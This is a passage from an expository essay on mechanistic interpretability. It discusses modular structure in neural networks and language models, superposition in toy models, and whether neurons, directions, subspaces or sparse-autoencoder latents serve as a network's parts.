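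The second proxy is coherence, meaning that a cluster's neurons respond to related things. Hod and colleagues generated images to excite a whole cluster as strongly as possible, and clusters generally responded more strongly to their images than random groups of neurons did to theirs. But the clusters did not specialize in particular classes, and removing one tended to affect the classes more evenly than removing a random group did.

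These results suggest that weight clusters have something to do with function, but neither proxy shows what a cluster does.

### Weight masks

An alternative is to start from a task and look for the weights behind it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze the weights of a trained network and then trained a mask that keeps or deletes each one. The mask's training rewards accuracy on one chosen subtask and penalizes every weight kept, so the surviving weights should be the ones the subtask requires.

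They looked for two properties of a modular design:

- **Specialization:** the network uses different weights for different operations.
- **Reuse:** the network uses the same weights whenever it has to perform the same operation.

To test specialization, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers (modulo 100), with an extra input to select the operation. The two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between. They then applied a mask that kept only the weights for one operation and set the input to select the other. A feedforward network tended to perform the operation whose weights remained. A recurrent network tended to produce invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

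Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks reuse weights by giving them two separate pairs of numbers to add. The networks learned addition twice instead of learning it once and sending both pairs through the same weights. After the researchers deleted the weights for the first sum, a recurrent network got 2% of first sums and 100% of second sums right. Deleting the weights for the second sum had the opposite effect.

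This is an almost perfect double dissociation between two copies of the same operation. A double dissociation can therefore show that two abilities depend on separate machinery, but not that the machinery does different things. Sharing depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on whether the operation was the same. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing data to a shared module is hard to learn because the same weights have to move the data and transform it.

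Networks trained on a dataset of simple text commands failed in a related way. They learned special weights for particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed all combinations. This kind of modularity would be of limited use for explaining a network. If a language model had learned to add separately for prices, dates and computer code, someone who had explained one adder would still have to find and explain the others.

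A search for groups of neurons can also miss modules that gradient descent did produce. In some of Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks, for example, the separation between modules appeared mainly after a rotation.

### Forty-six tasks in six language models

The networks above are small or classify images. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available language models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. The tasks cover four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9).

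Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to getting the answer right:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the gradient is 0.5, its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two prompts and the difference affects the answer. The score approximates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with its value on the other prompt, so researchers don't have to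 run that experiment for more than a million neurons.

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, and it was higher within domains in all six models. An algorithm that sorted the tasks into four groups using only these overlaps came close to recovering the four domains, with a score of 0.78 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

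They also replaced the activations of the top neurons for one task with the values from the alternative prompt while the model worked on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average if the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points if they did not. Language neurons were the most selective, with drops of 20.4 points on other language tasks and less than 0.5 points elsewhere. Selectivity was weakest for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points and the difference was not statistically significant.

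Tasks in the same domain use similar words, which might explain their overlap. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead. The best of four similarity measures scored 0.39 on the same index, well below 0.78. When they controlled for that measure, being in the same domain still predicted more overlap, but the effect was much smaller than when they controlled for cruder measures (a coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47). The prompts' meaning therefore probably accounts for some of the pattern, but not all of it.

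Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small as a baseline. It did well on the language tasks, but on the reasoning tasks it got both prompts in a pair right less than 10% of the time, where chance is 25%. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models, and most of the gap between within-domain and cross-domain overlap disappeared without the language tasks. They conclude that the modular organization depends on the model being able to solve the tasks and is not an artefact of the data or the method.

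This baseline is good evidence that similar prompts alone do not produce the pattern. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 lacks modules for reasoning, because GPT-2 mostly preferred the same answer for both prompts, so there was little difference in behavior to trace with attribution patching. GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training data. Repeating the analysis on one large model at several stages of its training would be a better test of whether modules appear when abilities do.

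### The other 99.9% of neurons

The results of Han and colleagues describe the most influential neurons for each task, and the separation between domains weakens as more neurons are included. Overlap within domains is 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, 4.3 times at 0.1%, 2.1 times at 1% and 1.4 times at 5%. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, so chance explains little of the decline. In the one model where they repeated the interventions at 5%, accuracy fell by 43 points within domains and by almost 17 points across them.

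Even among the top 0.1% of neurons, the domains are not very separate in absolute terms. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.05%, so tasks in different domains share about sixty times as many neurons as expected by chance. Two tasks in the same domain overlap by 12.9%, which means they have only about 23% of their top neurons in common.

The method also cannot detect some of the neurons that tasks share. Attribution depends on the difference between two prompts, so a neuron that is equally active on both scores zero even if the model needs it for the task. Such neurons may well exist, since *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that a small subset of neurons in language models stays highly active across different tasks.

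The main intervention has a similar blind spot. If the language neurons have nearly the same activations on both versions of an arithmetic problem, swapping one set of values for the other does almost nothing, whether or not arithmetic depends on them. Setting the neurons to zero avoids this. Han and colleagues did so in one 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B, with these drops in accuracy (in percentage points):

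| Neurons changed | Swapped: same domain | Swapped: other domains | Zeroed: same domain | Zeroed: other domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The selectivity remains when neurons are zeroed instead of swapped, which is strong evidence that some neurons matter mainly for one domain. But the effects within domains are much smaller than with swapping, because swapping gives the model misleading information, while zeroing only removes information. The model can do most of its physical and social reasoning without the neurons that seemed most important for it, although zeroing may underestimate their role if other parts of the model compensate.

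The result of zeroing the language neurons also leaves unclear what the language "module" does. All the reasoning tasks require the model to read a prompt, and many of the prompts are in ordinary English. If the model understood language mainly through these neurons, zeroing them should have lowered reasoning scores by more than 0.7 points. They may have a narrower function, such as making verbs agree with their subjects.

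### Modules from co-activation

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, assigned every MLP neuron in a model to a module. They recorded activations in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, then divided the neurons and the input texts into matching groups at the same time. Their algorithm looks for a division in which each group of neurons is highly active on its matching texts, and it penalizes divisions with very small groups.

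The resulting modules had recognizable topics, such as programming, mathematics and writing. With twenty modules instead of ten, a general writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues also used a simple classifier to predict a text's category from the average activity of the modules. With ten modules in the largest model, the classifier was right 75% of the time, compared with 71% when the modules came from k-means, a standard clustering method.

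But the algorithm must assign each neuron to exactly one module, and the researchers choose the number of modules. Yu and colleagues allow only one module per neuron to simplify the problem, and say that a neuron may also take part in others. The modules are therefore "decoupled" partly because the algorithm doesn't let them share neurons, and it would also divide an entangled network into ten groups.

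Co-activation is also weak evidence about what neurons do. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) describes a dispute about neurons that are mainly active on one language. Tang and colleagues (2024) found that switching off such neurons made a model worse at that language, while Le and Li (2026) found that intervening on them directly had almost no language-specific effect. The selective damage that Han and colleagues found is therefore better evidence of functional modules than the topics that Yu and colleagues found, even though it concerns far fewer neurons. The next step would be to remove Yu and colleagues' modules one at a time and see which abilities suffer.

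### Why training might produce modules

Two of the best-known explanations of modularity come from simulated evolution. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved logic circuits to compute a formula. The circuits usually did not become modular when the goal was fixed, but they did when it kept switching between two formulas made of the same subproblems, such as "(X xor Y) and (Z xor W)" and "(X xor Y) or (Z xor W)". A circuit with a separate module for each subproblem can adapt to the switch by changing only the part that combines their outputs.

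Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, found that modular networks can evolve without varying goals. Simulated networks mostly remained non-modular when selected only for performance, but modular networks evolved when selection also penalized connections.

Neither explanation fits language models well. Their training data contains many goals with common subproblems, but each update averages over a mixture of texts, so training resembles one fixed goal with many parts more than a switching goal. Developers often penalize the sum of the squared weights, but unlike a connection cost, this favours spreading a connection over many weights, because the penalty is 1 for a single weight of 1 and only 0.5 for two weights of 0.5. In the fully connected networks of Filan and colleagues, this penalty lowered the n-cut before pruning but also reduced the networks'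 advantage over their shuffles. Pruning is closer to a real connection cost, but removing 90% of the weights is unusual for large language models.

Another argument is based on simplicity bias, which means that training tends to produce simple solutions among those that fit the data. A solution that uses one module in many places has a shorter description than one that solves each case separately. But the simplest solution can be less modular. A network that computes both x² and x⁴ can use less computation by computing the second from the first, which makes one task depend on the details of another. The double-addition networks also didn't learn the simpler solution, even though reuse should have been easy.

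Han and colleagues propose that networks specialize because of interference. Near the end of a detective novel, predicting the next word may require logic to narrow down the suspects, social reasoning about motives and physical reasoning about the path of a bullet. If these computations used the same neurons, they could corrupt each other. Learning would also be harder, because an update that improves one ability would disturb the others. Brains face these problems too, but they also have to save energy, and using separate neurons for each task can help them do so. Language models don't have to save energy, so Han and colleagues infer that specialization doesn't require that pressure.

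Limited capacity works against modularity. A neuron used only for physical reasoning is no help on most texts, so a model with more to learn than it has room for can do better by using that neuron for other things too. Csordás and colleagues saw this when they trained one network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. The last layer was the smallest and filled up first, so later tasks had to share its weights with earlier ones.

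Together, these two pressures suggest that models will use separate neurons for abilities they often need at the same time and share neurons between abilities they rarely combine. One could test this by checking whether two tasks share fewer neurons when training texts often require both. Interference during learning would complicate the prediction, since it affects tasks that never occur in the same text.

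### Which kind of modularity Simon's propositions need

Simon's propositions concern how parts influence each other while the system runs. Connection strengths are only a rough guide to that influence, so structural modularity is not enough to show that a network is nearly decomposable.

Groups based on connections can also cut across groups based on function. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a graph of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2, whose links represent channels between heads. A standard algorithm divided the connected part of this graph into five communities. The three Name Mover heads in the indirect-object circuit all copy names, but the algorithm always put two of them in the same community and never grouped the third with them. The division's modularity score of 0.283 is hard to interpret without a shuffled baseline, because the algorithm looks for the best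 division and random graphs of similar size and density can score close to this.

Simon's propositions require a stricter kind of functional modularity than a double dissociation shows. Two departments of a company might each be essential for a different product and still have to consult each other about every detail of a joint project. Closing one department at a time would show that they specialize, but not that they depend on each other in joint work. Similarly, most of the tasks above test one ability at a time, whereas near-decomposability matters most for texts that require several, like the detective novel.

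A decisive measurement would work roughly as follows:

1. Use one set of texts to divide all of a model's neurons into modules, or its directions, in case the modules do not line up with neurons. Then keep this division fixed.
2. Take new texts that require several abilities at once. Replace the activations of one module with those from another text that agrees on a few summary quantities, such as which answer the module favours and how strongly.
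3. Measure how much the activations of every other module change, and compare this with the effect of replacing half of a module on its other half.

The results would fill in a matrix like Simon's. The model would be nearly decomposable if effects between modules were small compared with effects within them, and much smaller than effects between random groups of the same size. Repeating the measurements at several points in training, starting from the random initial weights, would show whether gradient descent produced the division. The interventions by Han and colleagues come closest to this test, but they measure effects on the model's answers, not on its other modules, and they change only the small fraction of neurons selected by attribution scores.

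## Superposition: more features than neurons

Han and colleagues looked for modules among neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A module made of polysemantic neurons would be hard to interpret because each neuron would have several functions.

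The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The residual stream of GPT-2 small can have only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. Text has far more properties worth tracking, such as particular people, places and programming languages, and nearly all of them are absent from any one sentence.

### A small network that shares its dimensions

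Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then to reconstruct the features. They used artificial data so that they would know what the features were. Each feature xᵢ was zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

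x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, b is a list of adjustable numbers, and the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. Training minimizes the squared errors, each multiplied by its feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity:

- When the features were always active, the two most important ones got perpendicular directions and the network ignored the other three.
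- When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the four most important ones shared the two dimensions, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90%, all five features had directions, arranged as a pentagon.

A network without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions. If two features' directions overlap, reading one picks up part of the other, an error that Elhage and colleagues call interference. Without a ReLU, this happens whenever either feature is active, and the added error outweighs the benefit of representing the extra feature. A ReLU removes the error if it is negative, so features in opposite directions interfere only when both are active, which is rare if they are sparse.

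In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, with two features in one dimension. Each feature is active (1) with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. If the network stores only the first feature and always reads the second as 0, its expected squared error is p. If it stores x₁ − x₂ instead, it makes a mistake only when both features are active, because they cancel out and it reads both as 0. Its expected squared error is then 2p², so sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

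The threshold depends on the second feature's importance. If that importance is I, which is at most 1, the two errors become Ip and (1 + I)p², and sharing is better when p < I/(1 + I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, p has to be below about 9% for sharing to be better.

As p crosses the threshold, a shared dimension becomes better than a dedicated one. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and saw similarly abrupt changes in trained networks. Some of the sharpness comes from comparing only a few candidate arrangements. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out b, and found that one of the transitions is gradual.

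The hidden layer h of these networks has no neurons, because nothing distinguishes its coordinates from other directions. When Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU there too, features began to line up with neurons. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron represented a single feature if the features were active at least half of the time. If they were active 5 to 8% of the time, the network stored eight features and every neuron was polysemantic. At frequencies in between, some neurons represented one feature and others represented several, as in real networks.

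### Three features in a plane

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation vector and that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others.

| Active features, each with value 1 | Readouts | After the ReLU |
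| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If one feature is active, the ReLU removes the entire error. If two are active, the network recovers each at half its value. If all three are equally active, the vector is zero, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

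Suppose each of three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Exactly one is active on 2.94% of inputs, and two or more are active on 0.03%. So features interfere on about 1% of the inputs where any feature is active.

The features are therefore nearly independent on average, but not on every input. On most inputs they do not interfere with each other at all, but on a few they cut each other's readouts in half. In Simon's building, by contrast, heat leaks slowly between rooms all the time. Both patterns can produce a small average interaction, so the average alone does not distinguish them.

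Interference is also more common in a whole layer than for a single feature. If the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream were divided into 384 separate planes with three features each, about 12 of the 1,152 features would be active on a typical input. Each active feature would have only a 2% chance of interference, but about 11% of inputs would contain interference somewhere. Packing the features more tightly would raise that percentage.

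Real features are not independent. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks preferred perpendicular directions for features that occur together and opposite directions for features that never occur together. This keeps interference low on typical data but moves it to unusual combinations of features. The networks' vulnerability to small, deliberately harmful changes in the input also more than tripled as superposition formed.

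### Later evidence

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the main results, so there is little doubt that they hold for the toy networks. It is harder to establish whether language models work the same way, because nobody has a list of their true features.

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they first seemed. If two features have one neuron each, rotating both features' directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons can form by chance from the random starting weights, even in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

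Other evidence comes from how a model's error changes with its width. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that in a toy model with strong superposition, error should fall in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows. For openly available language models, they fitted an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. This is encouraging, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. A more direct test would vary how much features interfere and check whether the error changes as predicted.

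*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto et al., 2026) revises the account of interference by showing that it can help when features are correlated. The paper's networks compress lists of the words that occur in pieces of internet text. If "guitar" and "drums" often appear together, for instance, overlapping directions let each word strengthen the readout of the other. The networks still use ReLUs to avoid false positives. This arrangement was more common in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, and it produced clusters of related words and circular patterns like those found in language models.

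In the original account, the overlap between features is noise that the network is better off without. Prieto and colleagues instead describe a network in which the readout of one feature relies partly on evidence from others. This makes the features less separable, because studying one alone would leave out part of how the network detects it.

Shi and colleagues report that Garg and colleagues (2026) studied how wide a layer must be for one linear map to read every feature accurately. The required width grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, but nearly with the square of the number active at once. A layer can therefore hold a huge number of features in superposition if few of them are active at once.

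### Does superposition defeat localization?

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, call superposition a central obstacle to localization. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Training pushes a network to represent more features than it has neurons.
2. So each neuron helps to represent several unrelated features, and each feature involves several neurons.
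3. So no neuron has one clear function, and attempts to localize a concept to a specific part of the network will typically fail.

They conclude that developers should build networks differently, with less communication between units that can each do more.

One could reply that superposition undermines only localization to neurons, since a direction can be a part even if it involves every neuron in a layer. In the work that Rabiza cites, Anthropic split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A person then scored the neurons and features for interpretability without knowing which was which, and the features scored much higher.

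The reply is right about the argument as stated, because the third step assumes that the only available parts are neurons or groups of neurons. But the reply succeeds as a defence of localization only if directions can serve as parts where neurons cannot.

There is good evidence that some features, such as sentiment, correspond to directions. The strong feature hypothesis goes further, holding that a network's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, each with one meaning, so a complete list of them would fully describe the network. Elhage and colleagues propose something close to this, that trained networks may be noisily simulating larger, sparser networks. Finding more interpretable directions does little to support the strong hypothesis, because researchers tend to look for features they can already name.

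Some knowledge may have no direction of its own. A chess program can prefer one move to another because it searched through many continuations, without storing a reason for the preference. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that minds contain tacit knowledge of this kind, which is evident in what a system does but isn't stored as a separate item. Some directions might have a role that makes sense only within a procedure, like the counter in a computer program that tracks how often it has repeated a step. Collecting the texts on which such a direction is most active would not reveal that role. A direction may also have a narrow meaning on those texts but represent something more general, such as whether a noun is plural, when another part of the network uses it.

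Given these doubts, even a complete catalogue of features would probably not explain everything. The doubts are less damaging to localization, since tacit knowledge could still reside in an identifiable group of weights. But they suggest that researchers will have to localize operations as well as features, and that the functions of some directions depend on context, as contextualists would expect.

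A feature can have several dimensions. Suppose a network arranges the days of the week around a circle. The natural part is then the plane that contains the circle, because moving forward two days is the same rotation from any starting day. Treating the seven days as separate directions would hide this, and the directions for neighbouring days would have a cosine similarity of 0.62, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

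Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts in language models span several dimensions and that some quantities vary along curves. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) says that sparse coding, which describes each activation with a few elements from a large set, can still help to find such features. The reply therefore still holds if its supporters accept small subspaces as parts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) departs further from the reply by questioning whether features correspond to single directions at all. A circular pattern is ambiguous evidence for a multidimensional feature, because the networks of Prieto and colleagues produced such patterns from correlated words that each had their own direction.

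Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can compute with features in superposition without unpacking them first. They trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 sparse features. The straightforward method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the networks handled more than 20 by making every neuron polysemantic.

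*Toy Models of Superposition* traces one of the mechanisms in a network that used less superposition. Feature A enters a neuron with a weight of 2 and leaves with a weight of ½, while feature B enters with −½ and leaves with 2. The neuron handles positive values of A and negative values of B correctly, because each feature's two weights multiply to 1 or −1. But when A is 1 and B is 0, the neuron also adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the output for B. A second neuron then pushes B's output below zero, so the final ReLU removes the error.

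One can understand this pair of neurons, but not by assigning each neuron a feature. The second neuron serves largely to correct the first, so describing its function requires mentioning another part of the network. This violates Burnston's condition of intrinsicality, even though the pair has a definite function. The larger network that Elhage and colleagues hypothesize has no interference, so it would not need the correction.

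Networks do not always learn to share neurons between computations. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute that began when Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to 100 features. The network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage disappeared when they removed from the task an accidental mixing of the features.

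Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained networks on the unmixed task. With squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity to another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to that other feature in every pair they tested. This supports the reply directly, because the part they moved was a pattern across polysemantic neurons.

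A network may not use a direction even if a feature can be read from it. Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed that, for any two features, suitable random networks with a single layer contain a direction from which one can read whether both are active. Nobody trained these networks to detect such combinations, and nothing in them uses the result. Like Craver's cubes, these directions exist but are not working parts.

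A layer also seems able to compute far fewer features than it can store. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that the number of features a network can store can grow exponentially with its width, but that a network of fixed depth and precision can handle only roughly the square of its width in features when computing a broad family of pairwise combinations. This limit applies to designs that must be able to compute every member of the family, and a smaller network may be enough for a single function.

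### Superposed storage in the 1980s and now

Van Gelder's "semantic superposition" requires only that a system represent several contents over the same space. The two rotated features above meet this condition, but they are not in superposition in the newer sense because their directions do not overlap.

Elhage and colleagues note that the term "distributed representation" has been used for two different kinds of code. A network could represent sixteen objects, made from four shapes and four colours, with four shape neurons and four colour neurons. This spreads each object over two neurons but keeps the features separate. It could also give each object a different on-off pattern across just four neurons, since 2⁴ = 16. The second code is more compact, but it works only if the network never has to represent two objects at once. How often items occur together is central to the newer theory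 of superposition, but Elhage and colleagues did not find it playing this role in the neuroscience they reviewed.

Ramsey and colleagues' older argument also concerned a different kind of storage, since their network kept all its propositions permanently in its weights. Superposition in the newer sense concerns activations, where most features are inactive at any moment. If features are sparse, researchers can at least identify which were active when the network produced an output, and test whether changing one changes the output.

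Researchers face the connectionists' problem again when they study the weights. Suppose a later neuron reads the first of the three features in the plane by using w₁ as its incoming weights. It also has a connection of strength −0.5 to each of the other two features, though these connections may serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such interference weights a central obstacle to explaining a model in general in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Researchers explaining one output can ignore connections from inactive features, but to explain the model on all inputs, they have to determine which connections matter.

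### How to show that no sparse set of directions exists

Failing to find feature directions in a network is weak evidence that none exist, because the method may be at fault. A convincing negative result would need methods that reliably recover directions researchers have planted in artificial networks, with widths and numbers of active features similar to those of the network being studied.

Researchers could then apply these methods to a language model, replace its activations with sums of a few recovered directions, and measure how much its predictions change on new texts. The texts must be new because a catalogue with a separate direction for every activation it was built from could reproduce those activations with only one direction per input, without explaining anything.

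If preserving GPT-2 small's predictions took close to 768 directions at a given layer on a typical input, no matter how many directions were available to choose from, that would be strong evidence against describing the layer with a sparse set of directions. The evidence would be stronger if the activations were no easier to reconstruct from a few directions than random vectors with the same variances and correlations. The test would also have to allow planes and other small subspaces, because otherwise a negative result might only show that the features have more than one dimension. A negative result would not settle whether the weights divide into components, because a network can perform a few separate operations on activations that have no sparse description.

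## Neurons, directions, subspaces or parameter components as the parts

Researchers have proposed four main candidates for the parts of a trained network: the units of its architecture (neurons and attention heads), single directions in activation space, subspaces with several dimensions, and components of the weights. One can ask the same questions about each:

- Is the division complete? Together, the parts should account for what the network does, with nothing important left over.
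- Is it unique? If another division does equally well, one needs a reason to prefer the first.
- Is it stable? Methods that learn a division start from random numbers, and a second run should find the same parts.
- Is it faithful under intervention? Removing or changing parts should affect the network as the division predicts, including in combinations that nobody tried while finding the parts.

### Neurons and attention heads

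Neurons are a good choice of parts on all four questions. An MLP layer consists of its neurons and the weights into and out of them, so a list of neurons covers the whole layer. The architecture fixes the neurons, so everyone who studies a network starts from the same ones and can switch one off without first approximating it. Much the same is true of attention heads.

But Craver's cubes would do well on these criteria too, so it also matters how short a description the parts allow. A division can be complete, unique, stable and faithful but still useless if nobody can say briefly what its parts do. This is a problem for neurons and attention heads, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long.

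In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude from two contrasting results that researchers should treat the choice of part as a hypothesis about a particular behaviour, and test it by also looking at larger and smaller parts. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read off details of an animal's task after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for them. Someone who studied only the selective neurons would have missed this. But Bau and colleagues (2020) found single units in artificial networks that had a clear meaning, and changing these units changed the networks' behaviour.

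### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its computation as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where x is an activation vector, such as the residual stream at one token. The first step turns x into a long list f of numbers called latents. The function σ prevents negative values and sets most of the latents to zero. The second step rebuilds x by adding up directions, one for each latent, in proportion to how active the latents are. This set of directions is the dictionary. It can have far more entries than x has dimensions, so it has room for the overlapping directions that superposition involves.

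Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty on active latents, often the sum of their values, and λ determines how much accuracy one gives up for sparsity. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

To check whether a dictionary is complete, researchers run the language model with the dictionary's reconstructions in place of the original activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that with a dictionary of 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute. In GPT-2 small, performance fell by 40% with dictionaries trained on general text and by 10% with dictionaries trained on data from the task. A linear function of the original activation predicts much of what the dictionary misses, so the errors are not just noise.

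Larger dictionaries reduce reconstruction error, but slowly. Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small. The smallest, with 768 latents, had a mean squared error of 2.72. The largest had 98,304 latents, 128 times as many, and its error was 1.14, still about 40% of the smallest dictionary's.

A dictionary's latents also depend on the text used to train it. Dictionaries trained on ordinary web text generally lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, whereas dictionaries trained on chat transcripts have one.

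### No canonical dictionary

Researchers once hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members cannot be divided further).

Feature splitting was an early sign of a problem with treating dictionary latents as the parts. One small dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger dictionary had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting alone would make a small dictionary a coarser version of a large one.

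Small dictionaries are incomplete as well as coarse. When Leask and colleagues added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones, some carried information the smaller ones lacked. Adding a latent usually reduced the smaller dictionary's error if the latent's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction already there. One such latent responded to the phrase "make sure". Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest.

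A different problem with large dictionaries is that their directions can be partly broken down into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It had 2,304 "meta-latents", used about four of them for each direction, and explained 55% of the variance. The meta-latents for the Albert Einstein direction included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a direction's meta-latents, it picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

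The sparsity penalty explains why such compounds appear. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" with perpendicular directions b and s of length 1, and an activation is b + s. A dictionary with separate latents for colours and shapes rebuilds it exactly with two latents, each with the value 1, so the penalty is 2. A dictionary with a latent for blue squares, in the direction (b + s)/√2, also rebuilds it exactly, but with a single latent of value √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, the second dictionary needs nine latents instead of six. If the dictionary has room for nine, training favours the compound latents, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

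The Einstein result is less decisive than it looks, because the pieces left 45% of the variance unexplained, and the remainder may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The network may also use a direction as a single unit even if that direction is geometrically a sum of others. One way to check would be to replace the Einstein direction with the sum of the pieces and see whether the model still completes sentences about Einstein correctly.

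Leask and colleagues studied only two models and did not study very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that works best for the task.

### Transcoders

Even a perfect dictionary would describe only what enters and leaves a layer. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the input to an MLP layer and has to produce the layer's output. Training minimizes

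‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λS(f)

where ŷ is what the transcoder produces, and one can then run the model with the transcoder in place of the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the outputs of several layers. Researchers use both types to trace how latents affect each other and the model's output.

Transcoders leave the attention layers unexplained, and researchers have found it hard to decompose attention with the same methods. Transcoders also don't explain what the network's own weights do. A transcoder is a separate network, usually a much wider one, so it may compute the same results in a different way.

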